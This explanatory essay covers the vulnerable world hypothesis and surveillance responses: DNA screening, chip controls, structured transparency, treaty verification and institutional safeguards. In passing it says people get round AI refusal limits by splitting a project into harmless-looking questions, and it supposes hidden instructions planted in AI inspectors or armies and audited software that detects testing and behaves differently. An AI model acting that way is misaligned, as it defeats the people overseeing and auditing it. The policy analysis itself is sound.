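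Mistakes could be a bigger problem than money. If one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, there are about 8,200 such people. An AI system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year would flag 8.2 million, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear bombs had already ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, 820,000 innocent people would be in prison, and the AI system would still have to make only a tenth as many mistakes.

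Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen surveillance and policing, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He doesn't say whether it outweighs the reasons against, which include the risks of helping despots stay in power and letting an intolerant majority control everyone's life. His paper therefore stops short of recommending the Panopticon, though people often read it as doing so. His argument supports only the capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. He suggests it may be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff.

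Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear danger. The system would take many years to build, while a blogger could explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. A government could instead build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to fully switch it on. But he also thinks that building a system carefully in calm times might keep a government from building a worse one in a panic.

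*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion did, there would be about eight in the world. Monitoring everyone to find those eight would be hard to justify if each could destroy one city, but easier to justify if any of them could release a pathogen that killed billions.

### Watching materials and equipment

Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, starts from a similar worry, that one person's share of humanity's resources might become enough to destroy the world. He suggests watching dangerous objects instead of people. If people can do great harm only with plutonium or a particular machine, a government can track those and leave conversations and home life alone.

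Controlling materials has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that the American weapon designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium. Energy isn't the obstacle either, since Nielsen calculates that a kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 of electricity. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium therefore provide much of the protection, and most people never notice them.

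Tracking works less well for materials with many ordinary uses. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, he rented a farm, which made his purchase of tonnes of fertiliser for his bomb look innocent. Customs officers noticed that he bought a small amount of another chemical from abroad and passed his name to the security service, which took no action. Tracking materials still produces a list of people, and somebody has to decide which of them to investigate.

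In his list for Forethought, Finnveden asks whether some dangerous technologies could spread just by people sharing information. If they could, inspectors would have no special object to track. Advanced manufacturing could cause the same problem for weapons that now need rare equipment. If a machine could build almost anything from cheap raw materials, inspectors would have to control the machine and check every design people gave it.

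### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from scratch requires its genetic material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. This screening would catch someone who openly ordered a dangerous sequence, and it reveals little about customers beyond their purchases.

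Screening of DNA orders currently misses a good deal. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that it no longer looks much like the original. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many such designs, and that after an update it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Some companies don't screen at all, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine doesn't need to order DNA. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a machine.

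The law was still patchy at the start of 2026. American rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain had voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require screening in the EU. Until most countries require screening, a buyer can look for a company in a country that doesn't.

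### Controlling computing hardware

Hardware controls would act earlier, on the AI systems that might design the inventions. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators keep a register of advanced chips, track them from the factory to the data centre and check who buys them. Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips. For example, a chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of these methods, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready.

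They also mention a threshold of 10^20 calculations a second for a cluster, in addition to the limit of 10^25 calculations for training a model. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training limit at full speed. The last column assumes that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the recent rate according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

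| Cluster speed (calculations a second) | Time to reach the training limit | Time to train an equally good model four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 28 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10^19 | 12 days | 3.4 hours |
| 10^18 | 116 days | 1.4 days |

A cluster at 1% of the hardware threshold could exceed the training limit in under four months. Each time regulators lowered the thresholds to keep up, they would bring more ordinary businesses under surveillance. Hardware controls would detect a large secret training project but would probably miss someone running a stolen copy of a finished model, which takes far fewer chips.

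### Limits on what AI will help with

AI companies can monitor requests and train their systems to refuse dangerous ones. This would catch many people who lack the skill to build a weapon alone. It would miss experts who need no help, people who divide a project into harmless-looking questions, and anyone with a private copy of a model without such limits.

People would lose more freedom as AI took over research, because whole subjects could become off limits if every capable model refused to help with them. A company or government could add to the list of forbidden requests without a public decision, and users might not be able to tell a safety rule from a political one. Monitoring that reveals an interest in pathogens could also reveal plans for a strike or a rival product.

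### A check that answers only one question

A sniffer dog can show its handler that a suitcase contains explosives without revealing the owner's letters or medicines. *Structured transparency* applies the same idea to data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes it as arranging information so that people learn what they need for an agreed purpose and nothing else. Garfinkel's *The future of surveillance* (2018) had already explored how society might gain more from surveillance without increasing its drawbacks.

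Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. For a system that checks whether someone is building a bomb, they would be roughly as follows:

- *Input privacy*: the computer analyses a recording without anyone seeing it.
- *Output privacy*: the answer doesn't let officials work out anything else about the person.
- *Input verification*: officials can be sure the recording is genuine.
- *Output verification*: people can check that the computer asked the agreed question.
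- *Flow governance*: no single person can change the question or who receives the answer.

Existing cryptography can do some of this. In 2010, the FBI was looking for men who had robbed a series of rural banks. It collected phone records from the areas around four of the banks, covering more than 150,000 phones, but wanted only the few that had been near several of the robberies. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way for phone companies and government agencies to compare encrypted lists and reveal only the numbers that appeared on more than one, which would have kept the other customers' movements private.

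Recognising a bomb in a video is much harder than matching phone numbers. The computer would need a reliable definition of suspicious behaviour that didn't also cover chemistry lessons, and analysing encrypted video takes far more computing power than analysing ordinary video. Even yes-or-no answers can identify someone if there are enough of them. If each answer halves the number of possible people, 33 are enough to single out one person among 8.2 billion.

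Apple's experience shows that the political problem can be harder than the technical one. In 2021, the company planned to check customers' photos against a list of known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its servers. Its staff would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and the list would include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Critics replied that a government could order Apple to look for other images, such as political ones. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022, and the following year it argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

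Finnveden asks whether citizens could verify that no surveillance was happening beyond what the government claimed. Cryptography can help prove that a known system followed its rules, but it can't prove that no other system exists. He also asks whether people would feel they still had privacy if a machine watched them constantly but reported nothing. The answer is unknown because nobody has tried this on a whole country's population.

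### Treaties that machines enforce

The same techniques could make treaties easier to accept, because countries often refuse inspections that would reveal military secrets. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead and through another that both sides accept as real. Beforehand, the owner secretly sets each detector so that a real warhead produces the same reading everywhere, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare one set to hide a fake. A team that included Glaser tested the method successfully on arrangements of metal cubes in 2016.

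AI could extend inspections to places where the evidence is mostly paperwork and software. An AI inspector could read every document in a foreign laboratory, report only whether it had found a violation, and then erase its memory. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden instructions in the inspector. The inspector could also check only the laboratories it was allowed to enter.

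MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might also enforce treaties, through each side's automated army or through independent "treaty bots". This could help countries that want to cooperate but don't trust each other. But it could also remove human judgement when it is most needed. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automatic system built to retaliate without exceptions might have launched a strike.

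An agreement that nobody can undo also gets riskier the longer it lasts. If a treaty has a 1% chance each year of becoming harmful because circumstances change, it has about a 40% chance of becoming harmful within 50 years. A permanent ban on some area of biology, for example, might prevent people from curing a disease that nobody knew about when the countries signed.

If the parties could end a treaty only by mutual agreement, neither could leave alone, but they wouldn't be stuck with a treaty they both regretted. This rule wouldn't protect anyone else. For example, two dictators could sign a treaty in which each one's robots defended the other against revolution, and neither would ever want to end it.

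### Huemer's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that no state has legitimate authority, finds this problem very difficult and considers three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, which has worked so far because there are few of them. People could build defences, but they may not foresee every threat, and Huemer thinks destruction is generally easier than protection. Or governments could monitor everyone all the time, including their own officials. Huemer calls this tyranny and asks for a better alternative.

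Huemer may be too pessimistic about defence, because the balance between offence and defence varies by technology and can change with investment. Tyranny also might not solve the problem. A government that monitors everyone is a single point of failure, and if people can't hold it to account, it has little reason to keep using its power to protect them.

Some defenders of open societies go further and argue that a worldwide surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely. States have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own citizens. A government that had to stay in control to prevent disasters could treat any serious opposition as a danger to humanity. It might block harmless inventions that gave its opponents money or influence, while keeping nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Governments also don't always solve the problems they have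 the power to solve. For example, many keep paying wasteful farm subsidies because a small, well-organised group benefits.

On this view, the freedom to do research protects people. Different groups can look for vaccines, better masks or stronger buildings, and one group's mistake doesn't stop the others. A central authority that wrongly banned a line of research would stop everyone who obeyed it, and those people would often be the least dangerous. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium, for instance, would stop law-abiding energy companies much more reliably than it would stop North Korea.

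This is a strong case against a permanent world police state, but a weaker one for rapid, unrestricted invention. Discovering a vaccine and a virus in the same week doesn't make people safe, because vaccinating them takes far longer than releasing the virus. If a weapon were so easy to make and so hard to defend against that it devastated civilisation by default, better masks would by definition arrive too late. Nielsen takes the possibility of such technologies seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive research can continue forever. He still wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions and science.

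Surveillance is much easier to justify as a short, reversible measure than as a permanent one, because the risk of abuse adds up over time. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose there is a 10% chance over the next century of a disaster that surveillance could prevent four times out of five, reducing the risk by eight percentage points. If there is also a 0.2% chance each year that someone turns the system into a permanent tyranny, the chance over the century is about 18%, and building the system makes sense only if the tyranny would be less than about 44% as bad as the disaster. But if the whole danger fell within one decade and the government really dismantled the system afterwards, the chance of tyranny would be only about 2%, and the system would be worthwhile unless tyranny was more than about four times as bad as the disaster.

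### The power to grant permission

Less intrusive controls also give a lot of power to whoever runs them. An official who decides who may buy chips or use a research model can delay a rival's project while approving a friend's. The official also learns what every applicant is planning, and can keep the reasons for a refusal secret on safety grounds. In a very fast-growing economy, even a few months' delay could ruin a company or leave a country far behind.

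England once controlled printing in this way. The Licensing Act of 1662 required approval before publication, limited the number of master printers and gave the London printers' guild much of the enforcement work. Officials could suppress criticism of church and state, while the guild protected its members from competition. The philosopher John Locke complained about the restrictions and the monopolies. The law was temporary, and Parliament let it expire in 1695.

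Licensing advanced AI or biology would be better justified than licensing pamphlets, but it would create similar incentives. Officials would depend on advice from the companies that already had licences, because those companies would know the most about the technology. Those companies would often prefer strict rules for newcomers. Researchers might also avoid work that embarrassed the government if their next licence depended on its goodwill, even if officials had never refused an application.

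### Forces that never disobey

People ordered to use such power have often limited it by refusing. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government. According to a source Bostrom cites, they had all three of the country's nuclear briefcases at one point, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers sent to the National Assembly acted slowly and reluctantly. Legislators got inside and voted to lift martial law within hours.

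Robots and AI systems trained to obey would not hesitate in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators currently need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. A ruler with a loyal automated army, police force and bureaucracy would need very few people. An elected president could also use such an army to stay in office, an employee of the company that built it could insert hidden instructions, or a foreign state could hack it. During an industrial explosion, a leading company might even build its own army.

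Automation could also remove most of the ways dictatorships end. Human supporters grow old, change their minds and compete to succeed the leader. A regime could instead save one perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its staff with fresh copies. Surveillance would expose conspiracies early, and robots would keep producing goods if workers went on strike. A foreign enemy could still defeat the regime, unless it governed the whole world. Together, these changes could make a temporary emergency power permanent, so a government has reason to settle whom its automated forces obey before it expands surveillance.

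### Safeguards

*Expiry dates* make the government ask for permission again. They worked for the English press, but their record in security matters is mixed. One part of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, was due to expire in 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it. The government used that part to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013 from leaked documents. An official oversight board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the legal power expired in 2020.

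An expiry date would probably work better if the law required a public report on what the system had caught and how many innocent people it had affected. Expiry must also disable the equipment, because a government can ignore the date if cameras and loyal robots keep working after the law runs out. Chips or AI systems that need a new licence to keep running could stop by themselves, provided the government couldn't issue the licence alone.

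A right of appeal helps individuals, but it can be slow. In 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, discovered that she was on the American no-fly list. An FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly. The government resisted her lawsuit, and a judge didn't order it to correct its records until 2014. During a technology explosion, people who lost access to AI or laboratory equipment would need a decision within days, from someone who could see the secret evidence and didn't work for the agency that denied them access.

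*Divided powers* would require several institutions to approve a search or a change to the system. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it can't operate without permission from multiple independent stakeholders. Suppose there are five, each with a 5% chance of being controlled by a would-be dictator. If any one of them could activate the system, the chance of abuse would be 23%. If three had to approve, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Requiring all five would make abuse even less likely, but any one of them could then block the response to a real attack.

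This calculation assumes that the five institutions are independent. If a president appoints the heads of all five, adding more won't help much. Audits by opposition parties and foreign allies would be more independent, but Finnveden points out that these auditors would need enough technical skill to check what officials told them. Secret courts show why it matters that someone argues the other side. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance received roughly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012 and rejected about a dozen. Officials may have brought only strong cases, and the court sometimes demanded changes, but it usually heard only from the government.

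*Surveillance that citizens can audit* would let outsiders test the system. For example, if they fed it 3,000 recordings of lawful protests and it flagged none, they could be about 95% confident that it flags fewer than one in a thousand such recordings. They would also need proof that the software they tested was the software in use, and that it couldn't detect when it was being tested and behave differently.

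Bostrom mentions another role for citizens, which is to review recordings flagged by AI. The system would hide the person's identity and send the recording to 100 randomly chosen people. The recording would go to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. If each viewer had a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless recording, about 3% of such recordings would reach the authorities. If the chance were 10%, perhaps because many viewers distrusted the person's religion or accent, 55% would. Requiring a majority would protect unpopular groups much better, though it might miss a plot that only a few viewers could recognise.

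None of these safeguards is much use if the government can retrain the AI, replace the auditors and ignore the courts. They have to be in place while people can still refuse orders, and they need support from institutions that the government doesn't control. Bostrom warns that even a system that kept to its rules might inspire surveillance systems abroad that lack the same democratic safeguards.
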